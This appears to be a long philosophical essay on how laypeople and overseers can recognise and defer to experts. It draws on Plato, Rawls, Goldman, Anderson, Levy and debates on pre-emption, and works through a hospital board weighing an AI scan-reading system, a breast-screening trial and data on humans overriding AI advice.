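Later in the dialogue, the Athenian raises an objection to his own model. At 857d he imagines a doctor of the first kind overhearing the second and laughing at him as a fool for educating his patient, who "does not want to be made a doctor, but to get well". Cleinias asks whether the man would not be right, and the Athenian says that perhaps he would. A fully trained patient, like an accountant turned radiologist, would not need to defer, but a partly trained one takes much of what she learns on trust. If she accepts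 the seven missing premises only because her doctor taught them to her, her agreement with his medical advice still depends on deferring to him as a teacher. Teaching satisfies the constraint without this circularity only where she can check the lesson herself, for example by comparing what the doctor predicted with how she feels a week later.

### The founding falsehood

In Plato's *Republic* (414b), Socrates looks for one noble falsehood that would persuade the rulers themselves, if possible, and otherwise the rest of the city. He would tell the citizens that their upbringing was a kind of dream, and that the earth formed them and sent them up into the light, so they must defend their land as a mother and treat each other as brothers. He would add that the god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers who assist them, and iron and bronze into the farmers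 and craftsmen. Children usually have the same metal as their parents, but the rulers must move up or down any child who doesn't. He would also tell them that an oracle has foretold the city's fall when a man of iron or bronze guards it.

Socrates himself wants to sort people this way because he thinks a city does best when each person does the work that suits his nature. The story justifies the same arrangement with premises about gods, ancestry and oracles. Glaucon says that the first generation will never believe the story, though their descendants might. The rulers would therefore have to instill the premises in children and appeal to those premises once the children had grown up. By then the citizens would "already accept" them, so anyone who defends the acceptance constraint needs to ask how the audience came by its beliefs as well as whether it has them.

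At Republic 389b, Plato allows rulers to lie to their subjects for the subjects' good, but forbids subjects to lie to rulers. Sharples notes that he supports this with the example of doctors who do not tell patients the whole truth about their illnesses. Even if such lies are sometimes kind, the lie about the metals in people's souls also hides the rulers' mistakes. A cobbler who had heard the real reason could watch a ruler at work and judge whether the ruler was suited to the job, but he cannot examine the metal in anyone's soul. So if the rulers misjudge a child, nobody outside their own class has grounds to say so.

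### Treating the patient by force

In Plato's *Statesman*, a visitor from Elea tells a young man who shares Socrates' name about a popular saying that anyone who knows of better laws must persuade his fellow citizens before introducing them. The young man thinks this is right. The visitor then asks what we should call it if the reformer uses "some gentle violence for their good" (296b, Jowett's translation). Suppose a skilled doctor forces a patient to do something that will help him but breaks the written rules of medicine. The visitor says the patient could call this many things, but not a medical error. Likewise, he says, citizens whom a ruler forces to act more justly cannot complain that he has done them an injustice.

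The visitor is right that a treatment does not become bad medicine when the patient refuses it. But a patient who is operated on after refusing can still object that he did not consent. The comparison with a ruler works only if making citizens worse is the one way a ruler can wrong them, which the popular saying contradicts. A ruler who uses compulsion does not try to satisfy the acceptance constraint. He does not need anyone to believe anything, so the epistemic reading does not apply, and the only question is the political one of whether he may use force.

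Plato offers a different standard in the *Gorgias*. Shaw reads 520e as implying that a political expert, unlike a doctor, must get the people he helps to recognise that he has helped them. By that test, a ruler whose citizens never see the benefit lacks political skill, even if his laws are good. Force has one advantage over the founding falsehood, because the people subjected to it know that someone has overruled them. They can protest or demand to see results, while citizens who believe the myth of the metals do not know there is anything to protest.

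### Arguing from premises one does not hold

The last option is to argue from beliefs that the audience holds and the speaker does not. Experts may be unusually good at this. According to Werner (2010), in *Rhetoric and Philosophy in Plato's Phaedrus*, Plato agrees with the orators that people find a claim plausible when it fits something they already believe. Plato adds that a speaker who knows the truth can best judge what resembles it, and so can persuade and deceive better than one who does not.

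*The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) describes an honest way to win people's agreement for reasons the speaker does not share. In public justification, as Rawls defines it, people argue from premises that they accept themselves and think others could reasonably accept. In what he calls reasoning from conjecture, the speaker instead starts from what she believes to be other people's basic religious or philosophical doctrines, and tries to show them that they can endorse a reasonable political view even if they might think otherwise. His example is religious toleration. A believer can accept it on the grounds that "such are the limits God sets to our liberty", and a nonbeliever can point this out to her.

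Rawls requires conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker must say openly what she is doing and that she does not assert the premises. She aims to clear up a misunderstanding, which may turn out to be partly her own. Even then, Rawls does not count conjecture as a form of public reasoning, though it helps people see that they can take part in public reasoning.

*The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman 2012) develops conjecture as a way to reason with citizens who reject public reason, and answers objections about insincerity, cultural imperialism and epistemic authority. Each objection suggests a condition that an honest speaker should meet. She must not pretend to hold the premises, and she can avoid this by disclosing that she doesn't. If she belongs to a more powerful group, she must not dictate to others what their tradition means, so she has to take "that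 is not what we believe" as a serious answer. She also needs to know the doctrine well enough to reason from it. This reverses the usual roles, because an atheist who explains to a Catholic what Catholicism permits is the novice and may have to ask a priest.

Some philosophers think it is manipulative to offer people arguments the speaker rejects, even when the speaker is open about it. Wong, in *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*, quotes Jonathan Quong's view that if we offer citizens arguments we believe to be invalid, we fail to respect them as people who can understand and respond to moral reasons. The reply is that taking someone's own beliefs seriously is a form of respect. Gerald Gaus imagines telling a colleague that her moral theory, which he thinks mistaken, favours one rule about property over another. He regards her as a competent thinker with good grounds for her beliefs,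 and sees no deception in showing her what they imply. Brian Carey proposes an honesty principle, under which anyone who offers a reason for a political proposal must declare whether she thinks it is a public reason sufficient to justify the proposal, so that listeners know when to be careful. Carey also points out that a utilitarian professor may properly present the best arguments against utilitarianism, even if some students come to believe them.

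Wong answers that Ada manipulates Ben even if she admits what she is doing. She is using him if she encourages him to rely on something she considers false because his vote will get her the law she wants. Unlike the professor, who has no stake in what her students conclude, a politician has a stake in what her audience concludes. Wong also thinks that officials owe citizens more than candour, because they exercise a power that all citizens own together. He compares an official to the co-owner of a grocery shop who spends the shop's money on boxes of ice cream because she loves chocolate. Her partner may approve because he likes another flavour, but she has still failed to decide on grounds that he could assess as a fellow owner. Wong does let an official use religious language with a religious audience if she also gives reasons of the common kind in due course. Conjecture can therefore supplement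 such reasons but not replace them.

Wong's charge seems too strong for a speaker who meets Rawls's conditions. When Ada says "you believe P, and P implies Q, so you have reason to accept Q", she can believe both that Ben believes P and that P implies Q. She then satisfies even the *Meno*'s demand for truth, and she has not caused Ben to believe P. But Wong is right that a speaker with a stake in the result chooses which of her listener's beliefs to work with. Ben may hold three other beliefs that count against Q, and Ada can leave them out while truthfully admitting that she doesn't believe P. Schwartzman's earlier essay *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) treats sincerity and candour as separate concepts. In everyday terms, if Ada leaves those beliefs out, she is sincere because she believes what she asserts, but she is not candid because she holds back what Ben would want to know.

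In *Motive Matters*, Neblo sets out the view that a speaker's beliefs do not matter because open debate filters the arguments of hypocrites, so "Belief is irrelevant if behavior meets minimum standards". This is plausible when listeners can weigh the reasons for themselves, since a proof is just as good when a hypocrite gives it. But people who cannot check a reason usually take the fact that an expert offers it as a sign that it is a good one, and that sign is misleading if she does not believe the reason herself.

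Suppose the head of radiology supports the scan-reading system because it did well in the hospital's own trial. The lawyer on the board does not trust trials, but he believes any device with a regulator's licence is accurate enough to use. The head of radiology thinks a licence shows very little about accuracy, but at the meeting she tells him he ought to vote for the system because it has one. If she stops there, he will assume that radiologists regard licences as good evidence. He may vote the right way this time, but when a supplier brings in a licensed system that has failed the hospital's trial, he will vote for that one too, and more confidently than before.

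She could instead say that she supports the system because of the trial and puts little weight on licences, but that someone who does trust licences has a reason to vote yes. She would be making the same argument, but claiming only that the conclusion follows from his belief. He could then ask her what is wrong with licences and whether the trial was any good.

If the head of radiology tells the lawyer what she thinks of licences, she may well lose his vote. He looks to her for guidance about medical devices, so her opinion gives him a reason to stop relying on licences. An atheist who admits that he does not share a believer's premise about God gives her no such reason to drop it, because she does not look to him for guidance about God. An expert who reasons openly from her listeners' beliefs is therefore most likely to succeed on subjects where they do not defer to her.

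## How a non-expert can recognise an expert

When listeners defer on a subject, they have to pick out the right person to defer to without the knowledge that makes her the right person. Plato argued that this is impossible.

### Only a doctor can tell a doctor

In Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of what is knowledge and what is not. He expects rulers who have it to give each job to someone who knows how to do it. Socrates asks how such a ruler would tell a real doctor from a pretender. Talking to the man about knowledge in general would be useless, because a doctor understands only health and disease. The ruler would have to ask about those and judge whether the doctor's words were true and his treatments right, which requires knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that in any craft, only a fellow practitioner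 can recognise an expert.

The principle that only an expert can test an expert also threatens Socrates' own practice. In many of Plato's early dialogues he questions people who claim to know about some virtue, while saying he lacks such knowledge himself, so by this principle he could not test them. But he may not be committed to the principle. Tsouna (2022), in *The Argument from Benefit*, calls the argument dialectical and therefore inconclusive, because it draws out what follows from Critias' definition and relies on distinctions Socrates need not endorse. A questioner without expertise can also expose some pretenders, as when a sight-lover finds something ugly that fits a claimant's account of beauty, but cannot show that anyone is a real expert.

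The philosopher John Hardwig took a similar view of modern experts. Goldman reports him as holding that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. She may gain knowledge by it, but she has no good reasons of her own for trusting this expert. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, quote Hardwig's claim that being rational sometimes means passively accepting what an authority gives us to believe. If Hardwig is right, nobody can meet the acceptance constraint on its epistemic reading, because nothing a hospital board already accepts would give it grounds to trust one source over another.

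### Esoteric and exoteric claims

Goldman replies by dividing experts' statements into esoteric and exoteric ones. An esoteric statement belongs to the expert's field, and a novice cannot tell whether it is true, either because she does not understand it or because she understands it but has no way to assess it. She may be able to find out whether an exoteric statement is true. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, but she may be able to learn exoteric facts about the experts themselves. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use to choose between two experts: how they argue, whether other experts agree with them, what third parties think of them (including the credentials they have awarded), what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

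A novice can seldom judge two experts' arguments directly, so Goldman allows her to rely on how well each expert answers the other's objections. To do this, she must already believe that the expert who knows more tends to answer objections better.

*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) gives the example of a man who rejects evolution and says that there are no fossils of transitional forms between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to the modern toothed whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The man repeats that there are no transitional fossils, and anyone can see that he has not answered the palaeontologist.

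Anderson then imagines that he had replied that two of the fossil animals could not be transitional because they were reptiles. The reply is false, but it sounds like an answer, and a layperson cannot fault it. A pretender therefore only needs to prepare a relevant-sounding reply to each objection. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to always outperform experts, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. That may be an exaggeration, but a novice watching a debate can detect only the pretenders who have not prepared.

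### How much a second opinion adds

Agreement among experts looks like better evidence, and its value can be calculated. If an expert is right about a yes-or-no question 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct, she says yes with probability 0.8 when the answer is yes and 0.2 when it is no. Her "yes" is therefore four times as likely when the answer is yes, so by Bayes' rule a novice who hears it should multiply the odds of yes by four. A novice who began at even odds is now at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If a second, equally reliable expert working independently also says yes, the odds multiply by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If the second expert says no instead, the novice returns to even odds.

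Goldman writes the general rule as a ratio of probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that the answer is yes, and let X and Y stand for each expert's saying yes. The two endorsements together multiply the odds by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first bracket is 4. Suppose Y follows a guru, X, and believes whatever X believes. Y will then agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so the second bracket is 1 divided by 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The odds also stay the same if Y repeats X's answer only 40 per cent of the time, whether X is right or wrong. The second bracket is then 0.4 divided by 0.4, which is still 1.

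Many real cases lie in between. If Y copies X half the time and otherwise works out the answer independently, Y agrees with a correct X 90 per cent of the time and with a mistaken X 60 per cent of the time. The second bracket is then 1.5, and the odds rise to 6 to 1.

Counting the experts on each side can therefore mislead. If five experts say yes but four of them copied the first, they multiply the odds of yes by only 4. Two independent experts who say no divide those odds by 16. That leaves odds of 4 to 1 for no, so the novice should side with the two. To use agreement as evidence, she must already believe that the experts do better than chance and that they reached their views at least partly independently. Anyone who wants to fake agreement can collect signatures from people who all rely on the same source.

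Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues against Goldman that a copied opinion can add something. As Alves and Posselt explain it, Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed, but what the novice learns from a follower may change them. Coady's example is a weather forecaster whom sensible people believe because they know his record. These people are good judges of forecasters even if they are bad forecasters themselves.

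Suppose the novice thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 80 per cent of the time, or a fraud who tosses a coin. She expects him to be right 65 per cent of the time, so his "yes" multiplies her odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. She then learns that her neighbour relies on him. The neighbour knows nothing about weather but relies on 90 per cent of the real forecasters she comes across and only 10 per cent of the frauds. The novice should now be 90 per cent sure that the forecaster is real. She should therefore expect him to be right 77 per cent of the time, and his "yes" multiplies her odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3.

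So Coady is right that a follower can add some evidence. But Goldman's formula gives the same result, because from the novice's point of view the neighbour is more likely to agree with the forecaster when the forecaster is right. However many good judges follow the forecaster, they cannot make his word worth more than 4, which is what it would be worth if the novice were certain that he was a real expert.

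Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on the work of a few colleagues, they would be good judges of which ones to rely on, so their agreement would still count.

The limit on how much agreement can add as evidence is clearest when a crowd shares a method. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines that Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements with 90 per cent reliability, while millions of other people use its strut, which is equally reliable. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker who knows all this, and that nobody misapplies either method, should think both answers equally likely, because if one of the strut-watchers is wrong, they all are. In the same way, a thousand identical copies of the hospital's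 scan-reading system would give the same mark to every scan, so their agreement would be no better evidence than one copy's report.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a degree or a licence as a special case of agreement, because the people who award it are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. A novice who relies on the credential must therefore believe that the examiners are competent and that their field contains real expertise. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health professions, which argued that practitioners with impressive credentials had little real expertise.

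People can imitate credentials by founding an institution that awards them. According to Levy, industry-backed campaigners against mainstream science have set up parallel institutions and prizes. They have also recruited people with genuine credentials, such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman reports a study by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. To take account of such interests, a novice needs only the everyday belief that people with a stake in an answer are more likely to give it. The figures do not prove that the company studies were wrong, since companies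 may choose to pay for studies of drugs that already look promising.

A party with a stake in a question can also hide that stake. Levy describes how the tobacco industry funded research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, which won it friendly experts and made its funding look respectable. Accusations of bias can be just as misleading. People who deny climate change say that climate scientists depend on grants, and many scientists do, so the novice has to decide whose incentives distort more. Goldman adds that a whole field may share a bias, in which case consulting additional members of the field will not reveal it.

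Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks that philosophers have paid too little attention to experts with interests of their own. Their standard example of testimony is more like a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to mislead. Guerrero uses the term "strategic expertise contexts" for situations in which both sides know that one of them knows far more, and the expert's interests differ enough from the listener's to give the listener some reason for doubt. For example, a surgeon may want a patient to accept that a bad outcome was just bad luck, and a scientist may want a grant.

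An expert is more likely to know the truth, but a lay listener cannot judge whether the expert's claim is plausible or confirm it with another layperson. Burge's default entitlement to believe what people tell us is of little help here. Comparing experts' interests also fails if everyone who knows the subject has a stake. The company that sells the scan-reading system has one, and the head of radiology may too if her department is short of staff.

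### Anderson's test on climate science

Anderson is more hopeful, and argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can decide which scientists to trust. She says the non-expert should rank the speakers by expertise, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields and scientists who publish in the field, up to the leaders whose work the others build on. The non-expert should also look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or quotations out of context, and ask whether the speakers answer to their peers. Speakers who avoid peer review, or who repeat claims after others have refuted them, fail this last test. Finally, the non-expert should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, and suspend judgement if they do not.

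Anderson tried this on the theory that humans are causing climate change, using a search engine and the links in Wikipedia articles. She found Naomi Oreskes's 2004 survey of the scientific literature, in which 75 per cent of the papers endorsed the theory or took it for granted and none rejected it. Another survey found that 97 per cent of climatologists who actively published on climate change thought human activity was a significant cause of warming. Thirty-two national science academies endorsed the theory.

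The Oregon Petition, on the other side, had 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject, it found one active researcher. A layperson could uncover faked agreement like this in an afternoon.

Few people seem to have taken the time to check who the experts are. Anderson cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who believed that humans had caused global warming fell from 61 per cent in 2007 to 50 per cent in 2010. She blames news reports that gave both sides equal space, and says that people with different politics tend to live apart and that people's values influence whom they count as an expert.

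Her evidence for the last of these comes from an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues. They showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When the authors said that global warming was a high risk, 89 per cent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that they were trustworthy and knowledgeable experts, but only 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors said that the risk was low, 51 per cent of the first group and 86 per cent of the second agreed.

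These participants were being somewhat reasonable, since a person who is sure of an answer should think less of someone who gets it wrong. But she can use this test only if she has already settled the esoteric question for herself, which a novice has no basis for doing. The result also makes it harder to justify deference from premises the audience accepts, because listeners may grant that a professor with the right credentials is an expert and then change their minds when they hear her conclusion.

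### Whether the checks only extend existing trust

Levy agrees that Goldman's and Anderson's checks are sensible, and thinks that most people already use them. But he denies that the checks can help someone who does not know whom to trust. The citizen in Anderson's account relies on peer-reviewed journals and national academies. Someone who believes that these sources are corrupt can look for credentials and conflicts of interest just as carefully and end up trusting different experts. On Levy's view, the checks extend a person's existing trust to new sources, and they work well only if that trust was well placed.

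To support this, he compares a novice who tries to decide whether climate scientists depend on each other too much to an expert in one field who judges a question in another. Philosophers call what the expert does epistemic trespassing and regard such judgements as unreliable, and the novice has less training than the expert. Scientists have to rely on each other's results constantly, and only someone who knows a field well can say how much reliance is healthy there.

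If Levy is right, the acceptance constraint offers little protection against bad experts. A speaker can satisfy it by starting from what her listeners already trust, but this will lead some of them to good experts and others to charlatans. Levy would rather improve people's surroundings than their reasoning. When trade spread beyond people who knew each other, buyers came to rely on regulation and trade associations, and he wants similar arrangements to make reliable sources easier to recognise.

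Levy's pessimism fits long-running disputes better than new questions. His main examples have lasted for years, often because skilled people worked to prolong them. He notes that where one of the checks could settle a dispute, people have usually used it already. The disputes that remain are therefore unusually hard. They are a poor guide to a new question on which nobody has yet set up a rival academy, and the hospital board may be facing a question like that.

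### Predictions that anyone can check

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. They raise Plato's puzzle of how a novice can mark an expert's past answers without already knowing the right ones. Goldman's solution is that a statement is esoteric only relative to a person's position, which can change. In 2000, ordinary people could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, a novice can infer that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is.

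This also answers Socrates' argument in the *Charmides*, where he assumes that only someone who knows medicine can judge whether a doctor acts rightly. That may be true during treatment, but a month later the patient's friends can see whether he is walking about. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there are many ways to go wrong, as when a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines. Once a novice has confirmed a few experts by their results, she can place some trust in the people they train and recommend. Some of her trust in institutions would then rest on results she could see, which weakens Levy's claim that the checks only extend trust she already had.

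A non-expert who judges someone by their track record has to believe that she is seeing the whole record. If 1,024 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one of them will get all ten right, and that person can advertise a perfect score. Success at one task may also tell her little about another. Levy points out that if your new brake pads work, that shows your mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. And since many patients recover without help, a non-expert judging a doctor needs to know whether the doctor's patients do better than untreated people.

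A good record does not show that someone is an expert. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but whose answers are almost always true because a friend, a world-famous mathematician, immediately answers any question he asks. Grundmann denies that Max is an expert, but a novice who only wants correct answers could safely rely on him as long as the friend keeps replying. To know how long that will be, she needs to know something about where his answers come from. She needs the same kind of knowledge to judge how long she can rely on an AI system with an excellent record on last year's scans.

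### A breast-screening trial

A randomised trial can produce a track record that is much harder to fake. Researchers in Sweden divided about 106,000 women at random into two groups. Radiologists read one group's mammograms with the help of AI, while two radiologists read each of the other group's mammograms without it. Random assignment meant that nobody could give the AI the easy cases. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

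A lay person who cannot read a mammogram can still understand how radiologists' accuracy is measured. When a screening misses a cancer, the woman may be diagnosed before her next screening, and a lay person can then see the miss, much as she can see Goldman's eclipse. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for pairs who worked without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it.

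She can use simple arithmetic to compare the two groups further. Suppose that they were the same size and that the group without AI had 100 cancers. Radiologists found about 74 of them at screening, and the other 26 appeared before the next screening. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer of these later cancers, or about 23. If those 23 were the 19.5 per cent that screening missed, radiologists must have found about 95. The AI group thus had about 21 more cancers found at screening, but only 3 fewer that appeared between screenings. Left alone, some of the extra cancers may have caused harm years later, while others may have grown too slowly ever to do so. A layperson can ask how many were of each kind, but she needs an expert to answer.

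She also has to trust that the researchers counted honestly and the hospitals diagnosed correctly. Most readers will trust them because they trust medical journals, and to that extent Levy is right. But they are taking much less on trust than if the head of radiology had told them that the system was good.

The hospital board would have to be careful about what it concluded from the trial, because the Swedish radiologists used AI to help them read mammograms, whereas the board's system would mark chest scans that no radiologist had read. The trial's interim results had also shown a 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer, so a busy department has a reason to want such a system regardless of its effect on patients. The board members can understand all this without knowing any radiology, and they can request a trial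 of the system they are being asked to approve.

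## Whether deference should replace the overseer's own reasons

Suppose the hospital runs its trial and the system marks 95 of every 100 scans correctly. The board now has a good reason to trust it. But the treating doctors, who are not radiologists, will sometimes look at a scan and think the mark is wrong, and the board has to decide whether they may override the system. That depends on what a person should do with her own reasons once she recognises that a source knows better.

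Joseph Raz, writing about political authority, and Linda Zagzebski, who extended his account to belief, hold that the authority's judgement should replace the overseer's own reasons on the question, which is called pre-emption. Zagzebski's example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is late and that fines are expensive, but she does not weigh these things in deciding whether to stop. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, defends the total evidence view, on which the overseer should add the authority's judgement to her other evidence, perhaps as a very weighty piece. Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy agree with Lackey.

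### The track-record argument

Raz imagines someone who first makes up her own mind and then gives the authority's answer some extra weight whenever they disagree. When the extra weight changes her mind, she errs only as often as the authority does, but when it doesn't, she still errs at her own, higher rate. She is therefore as accurate as the authority only if she lets it decide every time.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats predict better than people. If a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green about three times in four, matching the frequency they have seen. If their choices are otherwise random, they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

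Suppose the hospital's system marks 95 out of 100 scans correctly. If a doctor overrides it on 10 scans, 8 of which it had marked correctly, he loses 8 right answers and gains 2, so accuracy falls to 89%. If a colleague overrides it on 5 scans, 4 of which it had marked wrongly, accuracy rises to 98%. In general, overriding n yes-or-no answers, w of them wrong, changes the number of right answers by w − (n − w), or 2w − n. Overriding therefore improves accuracy only if the source is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

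The colleague may read scans much worse than the system does and still gain by overriding it, if she can tell which few cases it got wrong. Raz rules out her case by assuming that no other relevant information is available. Lackey therefore proposes better policies than "always follow the authority", such as following it except when one knows, or is certain, that it is wrong. The exception for knowledge cannot fail, since nobody can know a falsehood, but the exception for certainty helps only if people who feel certain are right more often than not.

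A doctor's opinion will seldom be strong enough to outweigh the system's mark. Suppose he is right about such scans 80 per cent of the time, his errors are independent of the system's, and nothing else favours either answer. The system's "clear" makes the odds 19 to 1 that the lungs are clear. His contrary opinion divides those odds by 4, so the probability that they are clear is still about 83 per cent. If he weighs everything correctly, he will still follow the system, but less confidently. This supports another of Lackey's replies, that a person can follow an authority every time without discarding her own reasons, because the authority's judgement may outweigh them.

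The loss of confidence can matter because the two kinds of mistake are not equally bad. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should change "clear" to "suspicious" whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 10 per cent. If he combines his opinion with the system's, he puts that chance at 17 per cent and orders another test. Under pre-emption he would ignore his opinion, put the chance at 5 per cent and send the patient home. But he is right to use his opinion only because it is independent of the system's. If the system had already taken account of everything he noticed, he would be counting the same evidence twice.

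### Whether the authority has already used your evidence

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* bases its case for pre-emption on this danger of double counting. In its example, a pupil named Sara believes from everyday experience that two events either happen at the same time or do not. She then learns that Einstein denied this. Einstein had the same everyday experience and was far better than she is at judging what it showed about physics. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she counts it twice and moves away from a judgement she considers better than her own.

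In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann describe the authority's belief as an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to stop relying on certain evidence. Grundmann compares it to learning that a red lamp is shining on objects that look red. Their appearance is then no longer evidence of their colour, however vividly red they look.

Grundmann restricts the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on something outside his field, or that the same evidence allows more than one rational answer. If the system was given only the scan, a doctor who knows that the patient has been coughing up blood can therefore use that fact. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* also defends a narrower version that allows rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range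 of cases.

The limits on deference affect how a layperson should respond to absurd advice. Zagzebski says that a patient whose physician tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour for life may stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient is then just weighing the advice against what she already knew. Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski cannot let the patient use medical beliefs that the physician's judgement has pre-empted. On his account, the patient needs a reason from outside medicine, such as the fact that she would have to swallow more than one pill a second, day and night. She may also reject a physician's claim that she feels no pain, because she has better access to her pain than the physician does.

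Otherwise, Grundmann thinks a strong feeling that an expert must be wrong should carry no weight. For example, if someone lengthened a rope that fits tightly around the equator by 12 metres, it would stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. Most people find this incredible, but it is correct.

With these limits, the two views are similar. Someone who weighs all her evidence should also give no extra weight to evidence that the expert has already used. The remaining dispute is over how often she can tell that he has used it.

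Arnon Keren has defended pre-emption through an account of trust. In *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism*, Jäger describes and rejects an argument of this type, on which trusting someone means lowering one's guard, and so not keeping one's own reasons even as a backup. The argument seems especially weak for overseers, whose job is to keep their guard up. Jäger's earlier paper, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), objects that pre-emption gives bad results when a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. A doctor who had correctly recognised a tumour would have to stop basing his belief on what he saw and base it only on the system's diagnosis.

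### How people do when they override

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined ten datasets in which people judged such things as skin lesions, faked videos and hotel reviews with advice from an AI system. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. In 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's first judgement was wrong, and people rejected the advice in about 14 of these (66 per cent). In another 13, the AI was wrong and the person's first judgement was right, and people rejected the advice in about 10 of these (80 per cent). The AI was therefore wrong in only about 10 of the 24 cases where people overrode it (43 per cent), less than the half needed for overriding to improve accuracy. Expert dermatologists did no better with explanations than with plain advice.

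Berger and colleagues improved results by about 4.5 percentage points with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the cases where it was right and rejected its answer in 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. On these figures, the second person overturned about 6 right AI answers and corrected about 6 wrong ones in every 100 cases, so on average the procedure did about as well as always following the AI.

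Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of judges deciding on bail performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, suggests that the successful judges were using information that the others ignored or misused. When researchers gave a statistical model additional information, it predicted the successful judges' decisions better and the other judges' decisions worse.

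A hospital board would be unwise to assume that any particular doctor overrides the system well, though it could learn from its own records which doctors do. It also cannot rely on people to step in where the system is weakest. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

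### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Einstein could think about Sara's everyday experience, but it is less clear that an AI system weighs anyone's evidence. Rico Hauswald argues that AI can still be an epistemic authority in a functional sense because, as *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* summarises his view, people's relations with AI systems involve the same opacity, deference and inequality of knowledge as their relations with human experts. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) says Hauswald can deny that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority, and that he changes the definition. For Hauswald, deferring to such a system means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify adopting the belief they suggest,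 and the outputs must be reliably connected to the truth.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age. Mizrahi thinks that language models are too indifferent to truth to deserve the status, and that nobody can hold them accountable for their output. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate they are.

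The board can meet Mizrahi's point about accountability by holding the hospital's managers responsible for the system. Bell's tree-ring analogy is harder to answer because it shows a limit to what reliability justifies. Someone who guessed that a tree was sixty years old should change her mind when she counts eighty rings. But she should still consider her grandfather's diary, which records when he planted the tree, because the ring count was not based on it. Similarly, a reliable system gives people a reason to accept its outputs, but they should drop their own evidence only if they have grounds to think the system used it.

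Lange thinks the usual objections to pre-emption are stronger when the authority is an AI system than when it is a human expert. Human experts can overlook something a layperson knows, but users impressed by an AI system's record may assume it has considered everything. Pre-emption can also trap people in a community with bad authorities, and AI systems can shape what their users see without the users noticing. A doctor who drops his own reasoning in favour of an output that comes without reasons has no other reasoning to replace it.

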